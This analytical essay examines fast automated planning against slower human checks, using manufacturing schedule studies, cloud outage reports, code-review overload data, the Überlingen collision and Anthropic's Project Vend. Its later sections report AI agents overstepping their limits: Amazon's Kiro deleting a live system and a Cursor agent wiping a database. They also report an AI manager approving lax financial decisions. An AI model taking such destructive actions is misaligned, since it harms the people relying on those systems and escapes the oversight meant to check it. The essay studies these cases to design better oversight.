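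*The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (Lin, Krajewski and colleagues, 1994) models how the cost of changing a production schedule depends on notice. For a product with a short parts list and low change costs, adding 15 units costs about 11 if they are due in eight periods and about 26 if they are due in four. Beyond 12 periods the change is free, because no one has started any of the work. Within three periods, the cost is high enough to effectively rule out a change.

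### Freezing the near future

The usual remedy is to freeze the early part of the schedule. The planner still recalculates at regular intervals, but may change only what lies beyond the frozen period. This separates how often the planner revises the schedule from how much notice the departments get. Suppose the planner freezes 12 weeks at a time and revises every two weeks. Each revision adds two weeks to the end of the frozen period and leaves the next ten weeks unchanged, so the departments get at least ten weeks' notice of any change.

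Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) varied the length of the frozen period, the length of the whole schedule and the method of freezing in an early simulation, *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*. They found that freezing up to half the schedule had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs, which suggests that a factory can gain considerable stability at little cost. But Lin and colleagues indicate that this work assumed known demand, and a frozen plan can't go very wrong if the planner knows what customers will buy. Sridharan and Berry later added uncertain demand and found that making fewer changes to the schedule required more safety stock.

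Lin and colleagues studied this trade-off with a mathematical cost model, which an earlier simulation had closely matched. They varied both the frozen period F and the revision interval R, under eight combinations of parts list, change cost and forecast error. They set safety stock to give a 90 per cent chance of not running out during a frozen period, so outdated forecasts in the model add to the cost of stock but do not worsen service.

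The frozen period mattered more than the revision interval. When changes were expensive, the cheapest plan froze the schedule for at least the time needed to buy materials and make the product, which was 12 periods for the short parts list and 21 for the long one. When changes were cheap, the shortest possible frozen period was best. If the frozen period was short compared with the production time, revising every two periods cost more than revising less often. For the product with the long parts list, the revision interval made little difference once the frozen period was long.

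As changes became more expensive, the best revision interval first lengthened and then shortened. Departments get notice of F − R, the freeze length minus the revision interval, which is the part of the schedule that stays fixed from one revision to the next. For a given freeze length, a planner who revises more often adds a smaller piece each time and fixes it further in advance, when changes are cheaper. Frequent revision can therefore be better even when changes are costly, if the freeze is long.

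Zhao and Lee (1993), in *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems*, reached a less favourable conclusion about frequent revision. They measured cost, instability and service in simulated factories with multilevel parts lists and uncertain demand and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that less frequent replanning improved performance. The two results are compatible if the freezes in the simulation were too short to shield the departments, but different rules for changing the schedule could also explain them. Lin and colleagues studied a single product with unlimited production capacity, so changing its schedule never took machines away from another product, as it would in most plants. Xie, Zhao and Lee (2003), in *Freezing the master production schedule under single resource constraint and demand uncertainty*, simulated several products that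 shared one limited resource and found that the choice of freeze significantly affected both cost and instability.

### Calm schedules and stale ones

These studies give good reason to limit how late an AI manager can change a job, and weaker reason to limit how often it can revise the plan. The manager could revise the plan every minute without disturbing anyone if each revision changed only work that nobody had begun to prepare. The freeze on changes would have to last longer than the job and its preparation combined, so that technicians isolating a pump would finish before any change could reach them.

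A freeze of this length is easy to justify for routine maintenance, because a job that was sensible last week is usually sensible today, but much harder to justify for work that depends on the current state of a process. Lin and colleagues found that the size of the forecast errors hardly affected the best freeze, but even their "high" setting was mild, since the typical error 12 periods ahead was about 8 per cent of average demand. The condition of a leaking tank can change far more than that in an hour, and the frozen plan may then send people into danger.

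Many manufacturers use time fencing instead of an absolute freeze. They make changes very hard for work that is about to start, and progressively easier for work further ahead. A chemical plant could do the same with a separate rule for emergencies, which would let it stop a job at any time on new evidence of danger but not for a small gain in efficiency.

The plant would also need a substitute for safety stock. A factory covers the errors of a frozen schedule with finished goods in a warehouse, but the plant cannot store inspections. The AI manager would instead have to leave some technicians unassigned, which it would tend to avoid if it were rewarded for using everyone's time. The 90 per cent standard would also have to change, because it accepts a one-in-ten chance of running out during each frozen period. That may be reasonable for pumps in a warehouse but not for people qualified to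 test a tank for gas.

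## Cloud outages in which automated planning layers spread faults

Unlike the factories in these simulations, cloud computing companies run real hierarchies in which plans change within minutes. Some programs monitor thousands of servers and write plans or policies, which other programs apply without human review. The planning programs follow fixed rules, so they aren't AI managers, but they can revise plans as fast as an AI manager might. The companies publish detailed reports after their worst failures, though outsiders can verify little of what the reports contain.

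### Amazon Web Services: an old plan over a new one

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns its name into a list of numerical addresses for load balancers, the machines that share incoming requests among servers. This list must change as AWS adds load balancers and others fail, so AWS automated the updates.

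AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two layers. A program called the Planner checks the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name customers connect to) and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so one can continue if another fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to the endpoints one by one.

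The failure involved two Enactors, here called A and B:

1. A starts to apply a plan, which passes the check. It runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans.
3. B takes one of the newest plans and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and writes its old plan over B's new one. The result of A's check is out of date by now, but A doesn't check again.
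6. The clean-up deletes A's plan, which is now the plan in force, and the endpoint loses all its addresses.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. It can happen whenever several versions of a plan are in use at once. Normally the next plan would have corrected the mistake. But the deletion left the system in an inconsistent state where no Enactor could apply any plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

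The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source at 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. AWS then turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them on again.

The race condition was a software defect that would be dangerous however fast the system ran. If A had repeated its check in the same step as each write, it would not have overwritten the newer plan. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, the endpoint would have kept some addresses, though perhaps old ones.

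The pace of planning probably mattered too. Suppose the clean-up deletes any plan more than 10 versions old. If the Planner writes a plan every minute, an Enactor that is 11 minutes late holds a plan that the clean-up will delete, whereas it would have to be 11 hours late if the Planner wrote one every hour. These numbers are illustrative, because AWS published neither how often the Planner writes plans nor the age limit. But if the limit counts versions, as AWS's description suggests, slower planning would have made the race much rarer without removing the defect.

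### Acting before the servers were ready

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 am, but AWS says the event lasted until 2:20 pm. Two of the failures between those times resemble a loss of time-scale separation more closely than the race condition does.

The first involved a program that manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and has to check the server every few minutes. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the outage, and the program then tried to re-establish them all at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the program put them back in the queue.

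Suppose such a program handles 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes but stays in the queue. Once the queue holds more than 500 requests, each one expires before its turn comes, so the program stays busy but completes no useful work. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

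The second failure began soon afterwards. Another program, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, had built up a large backlog. A health checker started testing new machines before their settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed, so the checker took them out of service, then put them back when they passed the next test. This repeated switching overloaded the checker and delayed its tests, which triggered an automatic response that took capacity out of service across whole groups of data centres. Engineers stopped the connection errors at 9:36 am by turning that response off.

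The checker reallocated traffic faster than the network below it could settle. Every test result was accurate and current, but a machine that was still starting up looked the same as a broken one. An AI manager that judged a repair plan while the plan was still being prepared would make the same mistake.

AWS added what it calls "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger the automatic response. Health checks can still run as often as before, but the response to a failed check can do less damage. This lowers the gain of the response, as if the manager who moved technicians every hour moved fewer of them each time.

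Automation also prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, a data-warehouse service. When credentials on its machines expired, software tried to replace the machines, but new ones could not yet start. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first failure.

### Cloudflare: good and bad files in turn

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model bases its estimate on a list of traits called features. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilt the file that lists these features and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

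Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A program queried a database for a list of columns to build a file of features, but the query did not specify which part of the database to use. After the change, the list included duplicates from a second part. The software on Cloudflare's machines normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

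Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across a database cluster. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the cluster, producing a bad file if that part already had the change and a good file if it didn't, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. If half the cluster had the change and each run landed on a random part, the network would switch between working and failing about once every ten minutes. Once every part had the change, the failure became continuous.

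Internal faults at Cloudflare don't usually come and go like this, so engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at about the same time. Engineers tried to relieve the first service that showed symptoms by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Because half the files were good, there would have been a 50% chance of a recovery within five minutes of even a useless remedy. Cloudflare doesn't say whether a chance recovery misled anyone, but such recoveries would make it hard to tell whether a fix had worked.

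The first errors reached customers at 11:28. By 13:37 engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped production of new files, and by 14:30 they had installed an old one worldwide.

The duplicates and the crash were ordinary defects. If Cloudflare had rebuilt the file once a day, a bad file could still have stopped the whole network, but the network would have stayed down, and engineers would probably have traced the steady failure to the latest file sooner. The short interval between rebuilds seems mainly to have made the fault harder to diagnose. The failure was global because of a separate choice to send each file everywhere at once.

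### Google Cloud: a blank policy record

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 involved only one bad revision. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report. Google's Service Control program checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within quota. It runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database, but Google copies policy changes around the world almost instantly.

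On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. Part of the code crashed when it encountered an empty field, but nobody noticed because that part ran only if a policy called for it, and no policy did. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy record with blank fields entered the database. It reached every region within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly around the world.

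Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had come with a "red button", a switch for disabling that check, and the engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google had not programmed the copies to wait a random and increasing time between attempts, which would have spread out the load.

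In its first analysis, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), Google attributed the outage to "an invalid automated quota update". Its full report doesn't identify who or what created the blank record. How often Google revised its policies apparently didn't contribute to the outage. The same record would have done the same damage if Google changed its policies once a year, provided it still copied them everywhere within seconds.

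After the outage, Google froze all changes to Service Control and stopped manual policy updates until it could repair the system. It also promised to make Service Control let requests through if a check failed, and to spread globally copied data in steps, with time to find problems, even where the business wanted near-instant consistency.

| | AWS | Cloudflare (November) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
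| Revision interval | Not published | 5 minutes | Not published |
| Time to spread | Immediate, mainly one region | Seconds, worldwide | Seconds, worldwide |
| Time to diagnosis | 50 minutes | 2 h 9 min | Under 10 minutes |
| Time to repair the original fault | 2 h 37 min | 3 h 2 min | 40 minutes; longer in us-central1 |
| Time until the last service recovered | Over 28 hours | 5 h 38 min | About 7.5 hours |
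| Main fix | Automation off until repaired; limit on capacity removed | Staged release; keep the last good file | Let requests through if a check fails; copy data in steps |

The table lists 11:28 as the start of Cloudflare's outage, when the company's timeline records the first customer errors. Cloudflare later said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but did not explain why this differs from its timeline.

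A fault that spreads quickly can still be easy to diagnose. Google's fault spread worldwide in seconds, but it was constant, and engineers diagnosed it the fastest. Cloudflare's spread just as quickly but took more than ten times as long to diagnose because its symptoms kept changing.

### Staged release

Two of these faults spread worldwide because a company sent a new file or policy everywhere at once. Companies usually avoid this with a staged release, which sends a change to a small part of the system first and continues only if that part keeps working normally. A company can therefore revise a policy often and still spread each revision slowly, much as a factory planner can revise a schedule often while keeping a long near-term stretch of it fixed.

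Cloudflare already released its software in stages, as *Code Orange* (2025), its plan to prevent similar outages, explains. Each team decides which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release should progress, and what should happen if it fails. New software goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to some customers on the free service, and then to a growing share of everyone else. If the measurements get worse at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version.

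For example, a new file might go to 1 per cent of the network, then 10, 50 and 100 per cent, with a 15-minute wait between stages. A file that crashes every machine it reaches would stop only 1 per cent of the network. A good file would take 45 minutes to reach the last machines. If a new file still appeared every five minutes, about nine releases would be under way at once, unless the company skipped some files or waited for each release to finish.

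Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a follow-up on the completed plan, reports more than 50 deployments of one system in seven days, often running in parallel with the releases before and after them. This limits the damage from one bad version but keeps several versions in use. Cloudflare can manage several versions at once because it runs independent copies of the system for different groups of customers. A chemical plant may lack this separation, so two crews working from different versions of a plan could share a pipe.

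A staged release catches faults that appear quickly, affect the part of the system that gets the change first, and show up in something the company measures. The bad Cloudflare file meets all three conditions. Google's blank record would have met them too if Google had released it in stages, as it did the code. The code had been in use for two weeks without a problem because no policy had triggered the defect.

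Staging new address plans would have helped AWS much less. No individual plan was faulty, as far as AWS's account shows. The Enactors applied and deleted the plans in the wrong order, so each new plan would probably have passed a trial on a few endpoints. AWS needed a better check at the moment an Enactor applied a plan.

Cloudflare rolled out its permission change gradually, which made the good and bad files alternate. Nobody had connected the rollout to a measurement of the file it would affect. A gradual change without the right measurement can therefore be harder to diagnose than a sudden one.

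### Why urgent security changes skipped the stages

Cloudflare did not release configuration changes, which alter the settings of software that is already running, in stages. A new setting reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare saw this speed as an advantage because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow update leaves customers exposed. It called rapid release of the bot file "critical".

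Less than three weeks after the November outage, the same exemption caused another. In its report on 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) says engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The protection required Cloudflare's machines to hold more of each request in memory, and engineers released that change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool, so they turned it off through the system that changes settings worldwide within seconds.

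Turning off the test triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Sites carrying about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. The urgent security change had gone through the stages, but this minor change skipped them because it seemed harmless. This is a problem for Goujon's proposal to let restrictive changes take effect immediately, because switching off a test looks both restrictive and safe.

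The delay needed to catch such faults can be short. Cloudflare's automatic alerts went off three minutes after the December change, and an automatic test detected the November problem three minutes after the first customer errors. Google's engineers were working on the June fault within two minutes. A five-minute trial on a small part of the network might therefore have caught all three faults, although alerts could take longer with less traffic to measure. For most security rules, five minutes of extra exposure is probably acceptable. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

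Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models overloaded the filter. Monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and service took almost two hours to recover. A five-minute trial could have missed this fault because the overload built up gradually. In response, Google added mandatory validation checkpoints to its release process.

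Speed also helps engineers undo mistakes. In December, Cloudflare's correction reached the whole network within about a minute, through the same system that had spread the error. Engineers could keep this benefit by rolling out new settings in stages but allowing an immediate return to a version that worked recently. This is safer than exempting every urgent change from staging, because the old version has at least been tried.

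After the December outage, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimated that extending staged release to all configuration could take months. In February 2026, with that work still under way, another change disrupted service for some customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. The change unintentionally withdrew the routes by which internet traffic reached them (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

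Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that the programme was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages settings for gradual release, and the bot software now keeps its old file if it can't read a new one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". This approach suits a bot filter, which works slightly less well with old data, but would not suit the control system of a leaking tank.

### Outages involving AI agents

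An AI agent could make the same kinds of changes as these fixed programs, and by 2026 companies had given some agents the power to change live systems. The biggest outages of the year, however, seem to have had other causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. OpenAI traced two periods of errors in ChatGPT and its other services on 25 July 2026 to an incompatible configuration update, but its summary does not mention an AI agent.

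The closest case happened in December 2025 and became public in early 2026. According to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarised, the AWS coding agent Kiro chose to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region in mainland China. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rights and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

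These accounts are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a destructive action that the access rights made possible. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?*, an article from February 2026, says AWS confirmed that its AI system made the deletion, but Amazon's statement doesn't describe what the agent did. Amazon added a deliberative check by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

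In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a series of problems at Amazon's online shop. An internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools. In that case, the agent's process model was out of date because it relied on an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer who might have caught the mistake followed the agent's bad advice.

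Speed played a more obvious part in an incident the following month. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's database in nine seconds. No reviewer could have stepped in once the deletion began, so the only useful check would have been one the agent had to pass beforehand.

None of these agents was repeatedly revising plans or allocations for other controllers. Each incident involved a single action or piece of advice, so little can be inferred from them about how an AI manager would behave over hundreds of revisions. The lack of a clear case involving repeated revisions is weak evidence that none occurred, since companies and journalists disagreed about AI's role even in the incidents that became public.

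### Trying a plan on one crew

A company could stage an AI manager's plans by giving each new plan to one maintenance crew before the others. But staging works for websites largely because they produce evidence quickly. If a service handles a million requests a minute, testing a change on 1 per cent of them gives 10,000 results a minute, and a fault that breaks every one of those requests is obvious almost at once.

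Suppose a crew does 30 jobs a day, and a bad plan doubles its rate of dangerous errors from one to two per 1,000 jobs. After 50 days and 1,500 jobs, the company would expect 3 errors instead of 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. An AI manager that revised the plan every hour would have replaced it long before then. The company could watch for warning signs that occur more often than errors, such as skipped gas tests or conflicting permits, but only for hazards someone had anticipated.

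Faulty plans are also harder to reject automatically than faulty files. Cloudflare's software could have counted the features in each file and refused any file with more than 200. A plan in ordinary language has no such limit. Software can check that the pump exists and the technician is qualified, but it can't as easily check that draining the pump at noon is safe while another crew works downstream. A staged release tests a plan by having some people follow it. If a website change fails in a staged release, a few visitors see an error page and can try again later, but the first crew to follow a bad plan could be badly hurt.

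## Fast automation and slower human reviewers: field data and accident reports

To protect that first crew, a company could have someone review each plan before anyone follows it. But an AI manager may have replaced the plan before the reviewer finishes reading it.

### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose revisions arrive at random at an average rate r, and a review takes a time T. Divide the review into n short moments. The chance of a new revision in any one of them is about rT/n, so the chance that none arrives during the whole review is (1 − rT/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches

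e^(−rT),

which is the probability that the version the reviewer approves is still in force. For a 30-minute review that starts at once, it gives these figures:

| Average time between revisions | Approvals still current | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 1 |
| 2 hours | 78% | 1 |
| 1 hour | 61% | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 4 |

For 95 per cent of approvals to be current, the average time between revisions must be about 20 times the review time, or nearly 10 hours in this case.

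Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't keep approvals current. Four people can keep up with a new plan every ten minutes, but each review still takes half an hour, so about 95 per cent of their approvals are for a plan no longer in force.

Queueing makes this worse when one reviewer examines every revision in order, because an approval is then current only if no newer revision is waiting. With random arrivals, the share of reviews that end with no revision waiting equals the share of time the reviewer is idle, 1 − rT. This is 50 per cent instead of 61 for hourly revisions, and 25 per cent instead of 47 for revisions every 40 minutes.

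Regular revisions are easier to review. If the manager revised the plan exactly every 40 minutes and the reviewer started immediately, every approval would be current for the ten minutes before the next revision. Approvals matter most when the plant is disturbed, but an AI manager that responds to events would probably revise the plan most often then, so approvals would go out of date fastest.

A stale approval isn't always dangerous. If the new plan differs from the old one by a single job, the reviewer can check that job in a minute or two. But several small changes that each look safe could together put two crews on the same pipe, and a reviewer who reads only the changes could miss the conflict.

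If the manager issues a new plan every ten minutes, it produces 48 in an eight-hour shift. One reviewer, at thirty minutes per full review, has time for 16. If every plan has to wait for approval, 32 are still waiting at the end of the shift, and the crews are following instructions written many hours earlier. If the reviewer tries to keep up, each plan gets only ten minutes of review. If plans take effect before review, the manager has issued three newer ones, on average, by the time the reviewer objects to the first. To avoid all three problems, the company has to slow the manager down or add reviewers.

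### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies keep good records of this kind of overload. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. The review is a deliberative check, and the code-review tool records the time and the reviewer's comments.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers had no spending limits on AI tools, and by the end of the study period about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

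| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. More people were also submitting code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as much to review.

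The review queue grew first. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the final decision. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but only because more of them received no detailed human review.

Reviews also became more cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, but the need for comments is unlikely to have fallen by half while the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

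Other changes reached the shared code with no human review. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while total volume tripled, so their number grew roughly ninefold. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Human reviewers were still busier than before, as they reviewed more than twice as many pull requests.

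Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. They also took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to a decision, though they didn't have more rounds of revision. The AI label wasn't assigned at random, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences in the kind of work developers gave to AI.

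### Why the code did not visibly get worse

If the overload simply caused reviewers to stop catching mistakes, bad code would get through and engineers would have to undo it. This would show up as more reverts, which are pull requests that cancel an earlier change.

Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes submitted more bug fixes in the following week, but they also submitted more new features, by about the same margin. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had caught little that mattered, or the AI reviewers caught much of what people now missed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

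A smaller decline could easily go unnoticed. If human reviewers catch a mistake that would cause a revert in 2 of every 100 pull requests they read, leaving another 21 per cent of pull requests unread would add only about 4 reverts per 1,000 pull requests. Engineers may also repair a mistake with a new change instead of a revert, especially if AI makes repairs easy. The number of bug-fix pull requests grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

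The merge rate is weaker evidence. The paper calls it essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Even a constant rate would show little, because changes are easier to merge when reviewers check them less closely.

The company measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reveal that people were examining less of the code. A plant that judged its AI manager by completed jobs could miss a similar decline in supervision.

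The comparison with a plant is limited because most pull requests change different parts of a program, so a new one doesn't usually replace the one under review. The company's experience is therefore better evidence about overloaded reviewers than about stale approvals.

### Who goes without review in open-source projects

Public software projects show a similar pattern, but part of it predates AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI software. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. This suggests the gap came from which contributors used AI rather than from reviewers treating AI code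 differently.

People who ran fleets of AI agents had the lowest review rate, below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower than others', at about 50 per cent, in early 2024, when the audit could detect no AI-written pull requests. The agents could therefore explain at most the later fall to below 30 per cent. Even so, these operators are the closest match in the data to supervisors of an AI manager, and most of their changes had no second reader.

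*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit review. Developers who didn't own the code they were changing submitted 67.5 per cent of these pull requests. Projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work, even though it would seem to need review most. The faster approval might partly reflect simpler tasks, since newcomers often start with small repairs.

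When people review AI code, they may spend more effort on it than on human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human code. It also describes research finding that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent is in effect a co-author of the code, so a deliberative check needs a different person.

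### Opposite instructions in the air

When a machine acts before a human reviews the action, the reviewer can still send a correction. But the people who receive it may already have a newer instruction from the machine, and they then have to choose which to follow. This happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany.

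Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that monitors nearby traffic. It first warns the crew that another aircraft is close and then, if necessary, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart and could also tell them to climb or descend.

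The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 103 | Last moment at which an order for a normal descent would have kept the required separation |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS tells it to climb and tells the Boeing to descend |
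| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | A Tupolev pilot points out the instruction to climb. The captain replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
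| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The human controller spoke seven seconds before TCAS issued its instructions, so he did not interrupt the faster system. But he was slower to see how the aircraft responded, because his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach its initial rate of descent. If that rate built up steadily, the Boeing had lost only about 150 feet by then, which would have been hard to notice, and about 22 seconds remained before the collision.

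According to the BFU, the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, much as the supervisor and technicians worked on pumps from different versions of a plan.

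Leveson reads the Überlingen accident as a failure to coordinate two controllers of the same process. She uses Leplat's term "overlap area" for a place where two controllers influence the same object, and cites his example of a steel industry study in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, although such areas were only a small part of the whole. Each controller at Überlingen also had an incomplete model of the process. The air traffic controller in Zurich didn't know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend, and TCAS had no information about his order to the Tupolev.

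Events moved too fast for anyone to discover the conflict. With ten minutes, a brief conversation would have settled which aircraft should descend. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls for part of the descent and took 23 seconds to report it, partly because the radio channel was busy. When the report came, an Airbus was calling the controller on another frequency.

But speed was only part of the cause. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and his direct telephone lines were off for part of the evening. He noticed the danger at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. Better staffing would probably have prevented the conflict between the two instructions.

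The rules were unclear about whether the crews should obey TCAS or air traffic control. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU concluded that crews must follow any TCAS instruction because they have no better basis for a decision. International rules now require pilots to do this even if a controller tells them otherwise.

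This rule gives priority to the faster controller only for one hazard and in the last seconds. It makes sense because TCAS has current measurements of the other aircraft and a single narrow task. An AI manager that issues orders quickly doesn't necessarily have newer information, as with the manager that had day-old reports. Still, a plant could likewise decide in advance whose order takes priority for each hazard. For example, a gas alarm that signals people to leave a tank could override both the AI manager and the human supervisor.

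A priority rule also needs a fallback for when someone breaks it. Engineers had already developed a change to TCAS that would have responded to the Tupolev's continued descent by reversing the Boeing's instruction within seconds. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, this would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

### An AI chief executive and the staff who caught its mistakes

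Few published accounts describe an AI that sets policy for another AI over several months. The best-known is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which the company had one of its Claude models run a small shop for employees. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the project's second phase, it got an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model.

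Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and rules, such as a minimum profit margin of 50 per cent. It also had to approve every financial decision. This removed the delay of human review, because Cash worked as fast as the shopkeeper. After Cash was introduced, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items fell by half.

Cash was not a very strict reviewer. It refused more than a hundred requests to give customers lenient financial treatment but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount would have. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive, and says that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. Approvals can therefore be cursory even without an overworked human reviewer. A company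 that replaced its slow reviewers with a copy of the AI manager could get prompt approvals that repeated the manager's mistakes.

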